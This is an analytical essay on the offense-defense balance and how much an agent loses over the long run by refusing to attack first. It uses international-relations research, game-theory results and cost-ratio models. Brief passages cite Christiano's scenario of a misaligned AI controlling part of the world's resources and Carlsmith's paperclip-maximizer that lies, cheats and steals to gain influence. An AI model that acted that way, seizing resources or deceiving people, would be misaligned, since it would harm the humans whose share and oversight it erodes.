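# Offense-defense balance and the competitive cost of refusing aggression

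## Why refusing to attack might cost an agent its place

The offense-defense balance is how hard it is to take something by force compared with how hard it is to hold it. Scholars of international relations use the idea to explain why some periods are more warlike than others, and writers on the long-term future have applied it to conflicts between civilizations in space. It also bears on the ethics of non-aggression. A non-aggression principle is a standing commitment not to attack, conquer or coerce others first, though it permits self-defense. Many people hold such a principle, for themselves or their country, on moral grounds. But an agent that keeps it (a person, state, civilization, or machine with its own aims) gives up options its rivals still have. Over a long enough time, it may lose ground to them, and its values may lose their influence.

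In the simplest case, two agents begin with equal territory, wealth, technology and skill, and no court, police force or stronger power stands over them. The only difference is that one will never attack first, while the other will attack whenever it expects to gain. We can judge how much the restrained agent lost by refusing to attack from the share of the total it holds in the long run. It lost little if it still has about half, but most or all of its starting share if it has a tenth or nothing.

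In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes observed that some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires, while others would be content within modest bounds. He argued that if the contented people do not also increase their power by invasion, they cannot last long "by standing only on their defence", so they should be allowed to conquer too.

Hobbes in effect assumed that attack is easy. He took people to be near enough equal that the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others, and he supposed that anyone who plants, builds or owns a good place can expect a band of invaders to come for it. Later in the same chapter he turned to kings, who also live with no power above them. They keep forts, garrisons and guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbors, yet he thought they avoid the misery of lone individuals because their subjects can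 go on working. Hobbes did not credit the forts themselves for this. Still, kings are his own example of agents who get by without a common authority, which suggests that the step from anarchy to conquest needs a further premise about how well defenses work.

Andrew Schmookler (1984) turned the argument into a theory of history, the parable of the tribes. Several tribes live within reach of one another, and all but one choose peace. The ambitious tribe destroys one neighbor and takes its land, then subjugates another. A third flees to a poor and inaccessible country, and the ambitious tribe absorbs what it left behind. A fourth defends itself successfully, but only by becoming more like the tribe that threatens it. In every case the ways of power spread, though nearly everyone wanted peace.

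The tribe that defends itself matters here because it has kept its land without attacking anyone. By Schmookler's account, it has still lost something, perhaps a great deal, because the pursuit of power makes societies indifferent to their members' needs. But a tribe can copy a rival's drill, taxes and metalworking without copying its wars. Whether every tribe could have done the same depends on how much force it takes to overrun a prepared tribe, a factor missing from the parable.

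### Copying a rival's strategy

Imitation is also the basis of a more hopeful argument. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) imagined a future in which humans control 99% of the world's resources and an AI that does not share their goals controls 1%. The humans could expect to keep their 99% if, for any strategy the AI might use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size had an analogous strategy that would win them about as much influence. That condition is the strategy-stealing assumption, where "stealing" means copying. The general idea is that agents with good values can copy whatever wins influence for others, and so keep their share. For example, a company that will give its profits to hospitals can run the same factory as one that will spend them on yachts.

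Jessica Taylor, in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, considered games in which each player chooses an action and the players then divide a fixed total of 1. The games are symmetric, meaning that if players swap places and actions, their payoffs swap too. If a coalition contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for some whole number k greater than 1, and knows what policy everyone else will follow, it can secure an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k. The coalition forms k − 1 groups, each as large as the opposition, and each group independently plays the opposition's policy. By symmetry, every group expects the same share as the opposition, so the opposition can expect no more than 1/k. With k = 100, the result is Christiano's 99%. With k = 2, it covers the pair of equal agents, since the other agent can adopt the aggressor's plan and each then expects half.

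Taylor noted that copying a rival is difficult in practice because the right move depends on a player's position. To copy a rival who sits on an oilfield, a player has to work out its own equivalent of the oilfield.

A moral constraint undermines the proof at an earlier point, the assumption that every player has the same actions to choose from. An agent that will not attack first has ruled out some actions, and if the aggressor's best policy uses them, the agent cannot copy that policy. In a two-player contest over a fixed total, losing options can lower the share an agent can guarantee itself but never raise it. The agent can still guarantee itself half if some peaceful policy does as well as any other.

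Christiano listed eleven ways in which the strategy-stealing assumption could fail, and one was that people have preferences about how they acquire resources. An agent without such scruples could pull ahead, and strong scruples probably do break the assumption. He did not expect the effect to be large, because he thought people's short-term preferences would mostly be compatible with defending themselves and gathering resources, though he was not confident of this. For an agent whose scruple is against attacking, that estimate is close to assuming that defense will work. He also allowed for an exception if the majority agrees to crush anyone unscrupulous. Agents with a non-aggression principle can hardly use this exception in time, because they may join in once the unscrupulous party has attacked, but crushing it earlier, on the evidence of its character, would itself be an attack.

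Christiano also lists threats, which raise a somewhat different problem. If 1% of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, the other 99% cannot copy them, even if they have no scruples, because they would be threatening to destroy what is mostly theirs. Taylor's proof does not apply here, because the total is no longer fixed.

Christiano thought the assumption wasn't really true but was a good enough approximation to act on. Wei Dai found the word "assumption" misleading, and Christiano explained that he meant something to assume for the purpose of an argument. Such an argument starts from the baseline that equal agents keep equal shares unless someone can give a reason why they would not.

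In a talk in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith listed moral constraints among the reasons an agent might lose its place. His example was a machine that wants only paperclips and is willing to lie, cheat and steal, competing with good agents who are not. He distinguished this problem from races that leave everyone worse off, though people often confuse the two. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose two agents start with 100 units each. In an arms race, each spends 30 on weapons to offset the other's, and both end with 70. Both would rather have kept their 100, so both have a reason to sign a treaty if they can find one they trust. Now suppose instead that one agent will not attack, and the other takes 60 units from it without spending any. They end with 40 and 160. No units were wasted, and the winner has no reason to sign a treaty. If a war would use up some of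 the winner's units, the two might agree to avoid it, but the restrained agent would still have to hand over most of what it would have lost in the war.

Treaties do not remove this sort of disadvantage, so Carlsmith looked to limits on competition itself, such as preventing certain kinds of agent from arising or growing strong. He found that prospect frightening too. The size of the disadvantage also depends on the rival. A rival with scruples of its own, or with something fragile to protect, may have no edge at all. Carlsmith worried most about power-maximizers, agents that value growth and resources for their own sake.

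### What the agent gives up

Non-aggression comes in weaker and stronger versions. In the weakest, the agent refuses to seize territory or resources that someone else holds, but it may still extort. A state can leave its neighbor's borders alone and take a third of the harvest every year, so a stronger version also rules out extracting tribute or labor by force. A still stronger version rules out threats such as "hand over the mine or we burn the town". The agent may still promise to hit back if attacked, because it is allowed to hit back, and without that promise it would deter hardly anyone.

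Conquest, extortion and threats are mostly about gain, but an agent may also attack out of fear. A preventive attack targets a rival who may become dangerous later. Hobbes called this "anticipation" and thought it the most reasonable way to secure oneself. A preemptive attack targets a rival who is about to attack, such as one whose bombers are already on the runway. An agent that renounces preventive attacks may have to let a rival grow stronger than it. If it also renounces preemptive attacks, it may have to suffer the first strike. Many people who condemn preventive war regard preemption as self-defense, so preemption is where holders of the principle are most likely to disagree about what they have promised.

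The most extreme position is to refuse all force. The term "pacifism" is broader, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pacifism* includes both pacifists who object to war in particular and those who reject all violence. Tolstoy recommended enduring violence submissively. The philosopher Michael Allen Fox accepts that his own strong pacifism rules out even military action to protect people from severe abuses of their rights. Hobbes, by contrast, wrote that a man cannot give up the right to resist those who come to kill him, because he could not be aiming at any good for himself by doing so.

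"Non-aggression principle" here means a commitment not to conquer, extort, threaten or strike first. Unlike a pacifist, the agent may keep an army, defend itself and retaliate. Read literally, the ban on striking first rules out preemptive as well as preventive attacks. Many pacifists would not call the result peace, since it rests on arms and fear. The definition also leaves open whether the agent may keep a defeated aggressor's land. This matters because a defender who may keep it can profit from other people's failed wars.

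The principle limits what the agent may do, rather than being one goal it weighs against others. Robert Nozick drew this distinction in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains that, on his view, a person's rights forbid others to do certain things to him even for the sake of a better overall result, and bind people before any government or contract exists. His standard example is the right not to be killed without provocation. Nozick wrote of "a libertarian side constraint that prohibits aggression against another", which teaching notes from Pomona College compare with John Stuart Mill's principle that only self-protection justifies interfering with someone's liberty.

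An agent that aims to minimize aggression in the world might start a small war to prevent a large one. An agent under a side constraint against aggression will not, even to save its own future. It can't make an exception when the stakes seem high enough, so it has to accept the disadvantage that refusing brings.

### The cost of restraint

The cost of restraint is the long-run share of resources an agent loses because it keeps the non-aggression principle, compared with an otherwise identical agent that does not. As a formula:

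cost of restraint = (share if willing to attack) − (share if unwilling)

By the copying argument, an agent facing an equal opponent would end with half if it were unrestrained. A restrained agent that ends with 40% has therefore lost 10 percentage points, and the most it could lose is 50.

Refusing to attack harms an agent only if it ends up worse off than it would have been if it were willing to attack, not merely worse off than when it started. If a large neighbor would have conquered a small state anyway, the state's refusal to attack did not cause the loss of its land. When there are more than two agents, refusing can also leave an agent better off, because neighbors have less to fear from a state that they know will never strike first and may trade or ally with it more readily.

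The measure counts shares, so it leaves out how much survives the fighting. Two aggressors who fight to a draw may each hold half of a ruined world, and an agent could reasonably prefer 40% of a peaceful one. The measure also leaves out the moral worth of restraint. Someone might accept a loss of 50 points and think it right to do so.

The central claim is that how much an agent loses by refusing to attack depends on the resources needed to attack relative to those needed to defend. Where a modest defense can hold off a much larger attack, the agent loses little, because most of the wars it forgoes would have left it worse off. Where a small attack can overcome a large defense, it loses a great deal, because it gives up real gains and stays exposed to a rival who is making them. Writers define the offense-defense balance in several competing ways, and the choice matters a good deal, but the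 basic reasoning is the same under most of them.

People who agree on the ethics can still disagree, or have no idea, about whether an agent that refuses to attack could keep its place in a thousand years. That is a factual question about weapons, distances and the resources needed to move things. Carlsmith said in his talk that people often tell him they are confident that war in space favors the defender. Their certainty struck him, and he went on to consider what would happen if they were wrong.

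## What the offense-defense balance measures

The claim that war in space favors the defender may mean that fortresses there would be cheap, that a surprise attack would gain little, or that no planet would be worth the trouble of invading. A person can believe one of these without believing the others. Political scientists ran into the same confusion when they tried to apply the offense-defense balance to wars on Earth.

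### Competing definitions

The modern debate began with Robert Jervis's article *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A security dilemma arises when the steps a state takes to protect itself, such as raising an army, make its neighbors less safe. Jervis argued that the dilemma gets worse when attacking is easier than defending, and he offered two ways to judge which is easier. The first is to ask whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defenses to offset each additional dollar a rival spends on forces that could attack. The second is to ask whether it is better to strike or to wait, given the forces both sides already have.

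Jack Levy (1984) found that earlier writers had used "offense-defense balance" to mean different things, including the ease of taking territory, the design of weapons, the resources each side had to spend and the incentive to strike first. He concluded that the concept was too vague to be of much theoretical use.

Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, proposed two measures of the offense-defense balance. One is the chance that a determined aggressor could conquer a state with comparable resources. The other is the resource advantage the aggressor would need for a given chance of success. He counted many factors besides weapons, including military doctrine, geography, the loyalty of the population and the likelihood that other states would help the victim. In 1866, for example, Prussia had a great offensive opportunity against Austria largely because Britain, France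 and Russia stayed neutral. Van Evera used "offense dominant" loosely, to mean that conquest is easier than usual, because he thought conquest is almost never easier than defense.

*What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines the balance more narrowly, as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker needs $3 million of forces to overcome $1 million of defenses, the ratio is 3 to 1. Glaser and Kaufmann treated the advantage of striking first, which Jervis had included in the balance, separately.

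The cost ratio extends the same measure to any kind of conflict. It is the amount an attacker must spend to overcome one unit of the defender's spending. It suits a question about long-run shares because it uses the same units as the shares. If we know what a rival owns and how much it would have to spend, we can tell whether it could afford the attack. Van Evera's broader measure would make this harder, because an agent with good weapons and no allies could get the same score as one with poor weapons and many allies. The cost ratio counts an ally's contribution as part of the defender's spending.

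The best-known figure in this field is a ratio of force sizes rather than strictly a cost ratio. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) gives the usual rule of thumb that an invading force must be three times as large as the defending one. But *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) applies the rule to the place where the attacker tries to break through. An attacker whose army is no larger than the defender's can still have three times as many soldiers at one crossing if the defender has to guard ten.

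Lohn also doubts that anyone could or should settle on one definition, since people use the balance to talk about expense, damage, coercion and mere inconvenience. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest speaking of "an" rather than "the" offense-defense balance, which depends on the attacker's objective, the form of conflict and the parties to it. A cost ratio therefore means little unless we know the attacker's objective.

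### What the ratio leaves out

First-strike advantage can be large even where the cost ratio strongly favors defense. In December 1941, Japan gained a good deal by striking first at the American fleet in Pearl Harbor, but it was nowhere near being able to conquer the United States. Hammes (2021), in *The Tactical Defense Becomes Dominant Again*, similarly distinguishes an advantage that an attacker can press throughout a war from one that fades because the attack runs out of strength before reaching its goal. First-strike advantage and the cost ratio do interact. Van Evera pointed out that a surprise attack that turns a 2-to-1 disadvantage into a 2-to-1 advantage matters little where conquest requires 3 to 1, but a great deal where it requires only 1.5 to 1.

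The offense-defense balance also differs from destructiveness. Van Evera held that thermonuclear weapons gave the defense an overwhelming advantage, because an aggressor can hardly hope to conquer a state that can retaliate with them. Yet destroying a city with such a weapon costs little, and preventing it is very hard. The cost ratio is therefore high if the aim is conquest and low if the aim is destruction. For the same reason, casualties are a poor guide to the balance, since armies can kill millions along a front that hardly moves and an easy conquest may kill almost nobody. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* raises this objection to an argument based on long-run death rates in conflict.

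The ratio also leaves out what conquest is worth. Suppose a province's owner spends 5 units defending it, and an invader would have to spend 15 to take it. If the province is worth 10 units, the invader loses 5 by taking it. If someone then finds oil there and the province's value rises to 100, the invader gains 85, though the cost ratio is still 3.

Finally, rich states often beat poor ones whatever the ratio. The United States overran Grenada within days in 1983, and would probably have won even if it had needed to spend fifty dollars to overcome each dollar of Grenadian defense. We could learn about the ratio from that war only if we knew how Grenada would have done with an American budget.

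### Whether easy conquest leads to war

Most research on the balance has tried to explain why wars happen. Van Evera listed ten ways easy conquest makes them more likely. For example, even fairly moderate states are tempted to expand, and existing borders become so hard to defend that states seize more land for safety. States also become more secretive, enter arms races, and break agreements more readily. All of this can happen even when leaders merely believe that conquest is easy.

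He tested the theory on Europe and the United States since 1789, and on ancient China. For Europe, he judged whether military and diplomatic conditions together favored aggressors or defenders in each period, what leaders believed about this, and how much the great powers fought:

| Period | Actual balance favored | Leaders thought it favored | Great-power war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Neither clearly | Neither clearly | Medium |
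| 1792–1815 | Aggressors | Aggressors | High |
| 1816–56 | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1856–71 | Aggressors | Aggressors | Medium |
| 1871–90 | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1890–1918 | Defenders | Aggressors | High |
| 1919–45 | Aggressors | Aggressors | High |
| 1945–1990s | Defenders | Defenders | Low |

Leaders' beliefs about the offense-defense balance match the amount of war very well. The actual balance also matches it, except in 1890–1918. European leaders then expected conquest to be easy, although machine guns, barbed wire and trenches had made it very hard to advance, and railroads brought up the defender's reinforcements faster than the invader's.

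In China, attack became easier over the Spring and Autumn and Warring States periods (roughly 770 to 221 BCE), so the theory implies that warfare should have increased. It also implies that the United States, protected by two oceans, should have fought fewer wars than other states, and more when Americans felt vulnerable. Van Evera judged that all three cases supported the theory.

The European result is weaker than the table makes it look. It covers only eight periods, and Van Evera scored them himself, knowing when the wars had taken place. He gave each factor roughly the weight it has in standard histories. It is also hard to tell whether leaders believed a war would be short, since those who wanted one had reason to say so anyway.

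In a paper on the offense-defense balance and war since 1648, James Fearon argued that easy conquest could make states more careful. A cautious leader has more reason to avoid fighting when losing a war may mean the end of the state. Van Evera thought the logic was sound but found very few policymakers who had reasoned that way.

Later statistical work produced conflicting results. Karen Ruth Adams (2003) studied the great powers from 1800 to 1997 and found attack and conquest more common in periods when offense had the advantage. Yoav Gortzak, Yoram Haftel and Kevin Sweeney (2005) found little support for the theory. Researchers have to decide which periods were offense-dominant before they can test the theory, so much of the disagreement about definitions carries over into the statistics.

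A greater advantage for defense may not always leave states better off. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Robert Trager and his coauthors model two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defense has a large advantage, because a small army is enough to keep the peace. They do worst when neither offense nor defense has a large advantage, because deterring an attack takes a large army and any war is a big one. When offense has a large advantage, war is likely, but it tends to be quick and do relatively little damage, so the states do somewhat better than in the middle case.

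Most of these researchers study how often wars happen, but an agent that refuses to attack mainly needs to know who gains from them. The First World War is a problem for the simple version of Van Evera's theory, since defense was strong and war came anyway. But Germany and Austria-Hungary, which began the fighting, both lost territory. Belgium, which had attacked nobody, got its land back, though it needed powerful allies to do so. If conquest were easy, there might be hardly any wars, because weak states might give up their land without a fight. A peaceful agent could then lose everything, and a count of wars would not show it.

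### Objections to the concept

In *War and the Engineers* (2005), Keir Lieber argued against the idea that technology drives the balance. Many writers had assumed that inventions favor attackers if they help armies move and defenders if they increase firepower. Lieber examined railroads, the new artillery and small arms of the nineteenth century, tanks and nuclear weapons. He found that technology seldom shifted the balance in the way this rule implies, and that leaders' views of the balance had little to do with their decisions to go to war. Railroads show why the rule is unreliable. They can carry an army quickly to the frontier, but beyond it the defender still has working tracks, while the invader can use only those the defender has not destroyed.

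Hammes thinks new technology is shifting the balance, though he agrees that it cannot do so alone. Cannons could bring down castle walls, but rulers first needed governments and economies that could produce cannons and keep them supplied.

Stephen Biddle emphasized how armies use their weapons. In *Military Power* (2004), he argued that armies have survived modern firepower since about 1900 by dispersing, using cover, and coordinating movement with supporting fire. Attackers on the Western Front could not break through for most of the First World War. The Germans did in the spring of 1918, using better methods with much the same kinds of weapons. Hammes gives a more recent example, Azerbaijan's defeat of Armenia, in which the attacker had modern weapons and ideas and the defender relied on those of the previous century. If skill can determine whether an attack succeeds, it is hard to tell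 whether the weapons themselves favor offense or defense.

A third complaint is that most weapons can be used for both offense and defense. A tank can lead an invasion or a counterattack against one, and a fortress on one border frees troops to invade across another. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* gives the example of missile defenses, which can be very destabilizing because a state that can shoot down its enemy's missiles can attack with less fear of retaliation. The essay concludes that technologies have no built-in balance and that peace depends more on statecraft.

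The cost ratio avoids much of this last complaint because it compares the two sides' whole forces. We can ask whether taking a province gets cheaper or more expensive, relative to holding it, when both sides have tanks, without deciding whether a tank is an offensive weapon.

Defenders of the concept can answer Biddle by assuming that both sides use their forces as well as possible. Azerbaijan's success would then be partly due to skill, which is separate from the balance. But historians can observe only how armies actually used their weapons, often badly, so a ratio defined this way has to come largely from models. Lieber's objection is harder to answer for wars on Earth, where the effects of technology may be too small to stand out from differences in wealth, leadership and alliances.

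The objections are not equally strong over cosmic distances. Skill might matter less if both sides had reached technological maturity, meaning they had developed nearly every useful technology that physics allows. They could have had millions of years to work out the best tactics, though they might still have to guess where an attack would come. We can also learn little from Lieber's cases about attacks between stars, since crossing that distance could change how hard it is to attack by far more than railroads or tanks did. Dual use remains a problem, because an engine that can speed settlers to another star can also speed a weapon there. Mistaken beliefs about the balance also remain a danger. Europe's leaders misjudged it in 1914 despite having recent wars to learn from, and nobody has any experience of war between stars.

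### How the balance changes with spending

A single cost ratio implies that if $3 million of attacking forces can overcome $1 million of defenses, $6 million can overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe showed that this proportion often doesn't hold. If a country builds a wall along half its border, invaders can walk around it. If the country spends twice as much and walls off the whole border, it gets far more than twice the protection. In 1940, Germany invaded France by going around the Maginot Line, a chain of fortifications that France had not extended along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost.

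Garfinkel and Dafoe formalize the balance with a contest success function, F(A, D), which gives the attacker's expected success when the attacker invests A and the defender invests D. The cost ratio at a given D is the smallest A that achieves a chosen level of success, divided by D. (Garfinkel and Dafoe divide the other way, so that a higher number favors offense.) They then examine how the ratio changes as D grows, which they call scaling.

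Their clearest example is the search for flaws in software. A system contains N flaws. An attacker looks for flaws to exploit, while the defender looks for flaws to fix, and each finds one per unit of effort until there are none left. Neither knows where the other is looking, so what one finds has no bearing on what the other finds. An attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed. The expected number of usable flaws is therefore the number the attacker finds, multiplied by the fraction the defender missed:

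usable flaws = A × (N − D) / N, where neither A nor D is more than N

Suppose there are 10 flaws. To expect one usable flaw, the attacker needs A = 10 / (10 − D). The last column shows the result if the attacker matches the defender's effort.

| Defender's effort | Attacker's effort for one usable flaw | Cost ratio | Usable flaws at equal effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.63 | 1.6 |
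| 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.63 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 10 | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| 10 | Impossible | None | 0 |

At first, more effort on both sides helps the attacker, because the two sides tend to find different flaws and the attacker ends up with more that it can use. Once the defender has found half of the flaws, further effort on both sides starts to help the defender. When the defender has found all of them, the attacker can achieve nothing, however much effort it makes. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

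The model assumes that programmers add no new flaws during the search. If they add flaws faster than the defender can find them, the defender may never reach the point where its efforts benefit it. If both sides tend to find the same flaws, perhaps because they use similar tools, the defender does better than the table shows. The model also assumes that a flaw is harmless once the defender finds it. This is often reasonable for software. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) note in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that a patch can usually fix the problem completely and reach users quickly. They contrast this with drone attacks on oil facilities, for which they knew of no cheap and effective defense.

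Ground invasions can follow the same pattern. Suppose an attacker can strike at any of ten points along a border and needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. At most one unit can usefully fight at each point, because any more troops would get in one another's way. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly. If each side has two units, the attacker sends one to each of two points, where it meets only 0.2 units of defense, and 1.2 units get through in total. If each side has four units, only 0.8 get through. If each side has five, the defender has half a unit at every point and the attacker cannot break through.

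Van Evera observed that larger armies first helped the offense and later the defense. Revolutionary France's mass armies could sweep past border forts, but by the First World War armies were large enough to cover the whole Western Front, so attackers could not go around them.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this pattern. A defender that fully covers a route must be able to stop an attack there, and with enough investment it must be able to cover every route. Lower investment must leave gaps that the attacker can exploit. Finally, the attacker must gain something if it succeeds at even one gap and nothing if it fails at all of them.

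Missile defense probably fails the second condition. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a ship defending itself with interceptors, shared equally among the incoming missiles. If each interceptor has a probability P of destroying its target, and a missile that gets past them has a probability Q of hitting the ship, then

expected hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

where A is the number of missiles and D the number of interceptors. Suppose P is 80% and every missile that gets past the interceptors hits. Against 5 missiles, the ship needs 5 interceptors to keep the expected number of hits down to one. Against 25 missiles it needs 50 interceptors, and against 125 it needs 375. The number of interceptors needed per missile rises from one to two to three, so the cost ratio keeps falling even if missiles and interceptors cost the same. In principle, the ship could surround itself with so many interceptors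 that nothing could get through, but they would probably interfere with or destroy one another first. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defensive drones might do better, because they can hover in place, coordinate their movements and take on several attackers in turn.

With the same technology, an agent that refuses to attack may therefore be exposed at one level of wealth and safe at another. Its safety depends heavily on how many routes it has to defend. A planet can be attacked from every direction, and the area a defender has to watch grows with the square of the distance at which it must stop the attacker.

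## How the cost of restraint depends on the balance

Even a planet that can be attacked from every direction is safe if taking it would use more resources than it is worth. We can therefore connect the cost ratio to what happens to a peaceful agent by asking how much defense makes an attack unprofitable.

### The defense that makes an attack unprofitable

Suppose an agent owns a holding worth V, such as a province or a planet, and spends d on defending it. An attacker must spend r times d to take it, where r is the cost ratio. Fighting and resistance use up part of the holding's value, so the conqueror gets only a share of it, s. The attacker spends rd and gains sV, so the attack does not pay if

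d ≥ sV / r

The table gives the result for a holding worth 100 that a conqueror could take undamaged (V = 100, s = 1). The last column shows the size of attack needed to overcome an owner who spent everything on defense.

| Cost ratio | Defense needed | Left for the owner | Attack that beats an all-out defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 95 | Over 2,000 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | Over 200 |
| 0.5 | 200 | Nothing | Over 50 |

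At a ratio of 20, the owner can make attack unprofitable by spending a twentieth of its wealth on defense. At 2, it has to spend half. At 0.5, it would need defenses worth twice as much as the wealth they protect, which no one can afford. In general, an owner can afford to make attack unprofitable only if r is at least s, since otherwise the required spending, sV/r, exceeds V.

An agent in the bottom row cannot survive by defense alone, but it may survive if it has allies or retaliatory weapons that an enemy cannot destroy in a first strike. It could also make its holding less valuable to a conqueror, as Russian armies did in 1812 when they stripped the countryside while retreating from Napoleon. The non-aggression principle allows an agent to destroy its own property in this way. If the agent could reduce s to 0.2, it would need defenses of 40 even at a cost ratio of 0.5, which is within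 its means.

### Why defense spending is not the cost of restraint

An aggressor that lives among other aggressors needs the same defenses as an agent that keeps the non-aggression principle, so the figures of 5, 50 and 200 don't measure what an agent loses by keeping it. If two otherwise identical agents each spend 50 on defense, that spending puts neither at a disadvantage. The one that keeps the principle loses only the gain from the conquests, first strikes and threats that it refuses to make.

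At a cost ratio of 20, a neighbor who spends 2 on defending a holding worth 100 can be conquered by anyone willing to spend 40. An unscrupulous agent gains 60 by taking the holding, and a restrained agent forgoes that 60. But if the neighbor spends 5, an attack costs 100 and gains nothing, so an unscrupulous agent that calculates well will leave the neighbor alone too. Where defense is cheap, then, refusing to conquer costs an agent only what it could have gained from neighbors who spend too little on defense.

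Threats can be worth more than conquest. The same unscrupulous agent could tell the careless neighbor to pay 80 or lose everything. The neighbor would rather pay, and the agent ends up with 80 instead of 60 because it avoids most of the expense of fighting. Once the neighbor spends 5 on defense, it has no reason to believe a threat of conquest. It might still believe a threat to destroy the holding, since destroying it may take far fewer resources than seizing it.

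Forgoing first strikes costs an agent whatever it would have gained by moving first.

At a cost ratio of 0.5, the restrained agent can lose everything. Suppose two equal agents both want to attack. Whichever attacks first wins, so each has an even chance of winning and an expected share of half the total. If one of them will never attack first, the other can choose when to attack and take everything, which reduces the restrained agent's expected share from 50% to zero.

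### What the conqueror still has to pay

The threshold omits what a conqueror may have to spend to defend what it has taken. If other predators are waiting, a holding worth V is worth only V − d to its new owner, who must spend d on defense just as the old owner did. The attacker then gains nothing if rd ≥ V − d, so the old owner needs to spend only V/(r + 1) on defense.

If only two agents are left, conquest is worth more than the simple threshold implies, because the winner gains the other's holding and, with nobody left to attack it, can stop spending on defense. Each agent therefore has to spend V/(r − 1) to be safe from the other.

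| Cost ratio | Many predators | Simple threshold | Last two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.8 | 5 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 33 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 67 | 200 | Impossible |

These details hardly matter when defense has a large advantage. At a ratio of 2, they determine whether the owner keeps two thirds of its wealth or none. The bottom row is a little less bleak than before when there are many predators, but only because a holding that everyone can attack is worth little to anyone.

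*Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) models a similar motive. Two countries choose how heavily to arm, see each other's choice and then decide whether to fight. When war costs very little, even evenly matched countries attack, because the winner will not have to pay for arms in the future. The survey *Economics of Conflict* also reports that longer time horizons can cause conflict between parties that would otherwise have settled. Patience can therefore make an agent more aggressive, since one that expects to last a million years would save that many years of defense spending by removing its last rival.

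### Rivals who do not care about profit

The attackers considered so far have all wanted to come out ahead, but a spiteful rival will spend everything it has to bring another agent down, even at a loss. If the rival has resources R and the cost ratio is r, the defender must spend at least R/r on defense. At a cost ratio of 20, a rival with 100 requires a defense of 5, the same as before. If a defender with 100 spends all of it on defense, an attacker must spend more than 2,000, or twenty times the defender's holdings, to defeat it.

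An aggressor might reach that size by conquest. Suppose it and its neighbors each start with 100, and each neighbor spends only 1 on defense. Conquering a neighbor uses up 20, so the aggressor gains 80 each time. After 24 conquests it has 2,020 and can overwhelm anyone, however well defended. A profit-seeker of that size would still leave a defender with defenses of 5 alone, because it would have to spend 100 to gain 100, but a spiteful aggressor would attack anyway. But if the neighbors had each spent 5 on defense, the aggressor would have gained nothing from its first conquest and would never have grown.

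So a restrained agent benefits from its neighbors' defenses. In this example, every conquest adds 80 to the aggressor's resources, and the restrained agent must spend another 4 to stay safe. Raising a neighbor's defenses from 1 to 5 before the attack would also have taken 4. When s = 1, the two amounts are equal for any values of V, r and d. If ten peaceful agents are within the aggressor's reach, each must spend another 4 when a neighbor falls, or 40 in all. Together they would do much better to spend 4 on the neighbor's defenses before the attack, and the principle doesn't forbid this. Niou and Ordeshook (1990), in *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, modeled states that compete for a divisible resource with no one to enforce agreements, and found that all of them can keep their sovereignty.

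At a cost ratio of 2, the restrained agent has far less time. An all-out defense fails against an attacker with more than 200, and an aggressor that gains 80 from each conquest passes 200 after two conquests.

Competition among a few agents may encourage spite, because one agent can improve its relative position by hurting another, even if it also harms itself. *Evolutionary determinants of war* (2015) examines small sets of players, such as neighboring countries, whose preferences evolve according to how well they do. These players reject a wider range of peaceful divisions in favor of war than players who care only about their own gains.

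Selection may also favor agents that put more of their wealth into force. Levine and Modica (2013), in *Anti-Malthus*, argued that when societies expand through conflict, the institutions that last are those that produce large free resources and direct them toward state power. In related work, they described these institutions as having inefficiently high taxes. Like Schmookler's parable, which it closely resembles, this argument assumes that conquest happens often enough to drive selection. At a cost ratio of 20, careful neighbors would leave few opportunities for conquest.

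### When nobody can be sure who will win

In the threshold model, an attacker that spends slightly more than rd always wins, and one that spends slightly less always loses. Real fights are less certain, so economists describe them with contest success functions like the one that Garfinkel and Dafoe used. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared the two main kinds. In the older one, which the economist Gordon Tullock had introduced, success depends on the ratio of the two efforts:

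side 1's chance = C₁^m / (C₁^m + C₂^m)

Here C₁ and C₂ are the efforts and m is their decisiveness, or how strongly an advantage in force affects the result. We can also read the formula as each side's share of the prize. If side 1 has twice the force of side 2, its share is 0.59 when m is 0.5, 0.67 when m is 1, and 0.89 when m is 3. As m grows without limit, the larger force's probability of winning approaches 1.

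Decisiveness is separate from the cost ratio. We can include both by counting each unit of the attacker's spending as 1/r of a unit of force. An attacker that spends r times as much as the defender then has an even chance of winning, and m determines how quickly its chances improve as it spends more.

If a holding is worth 100 and the cost ratio is 20, the defense needed to make every attack a losing bet is as follows:

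| Decisiveness | Defense needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | No amount is enough |
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2.6 |
| Unlimited | 5 |

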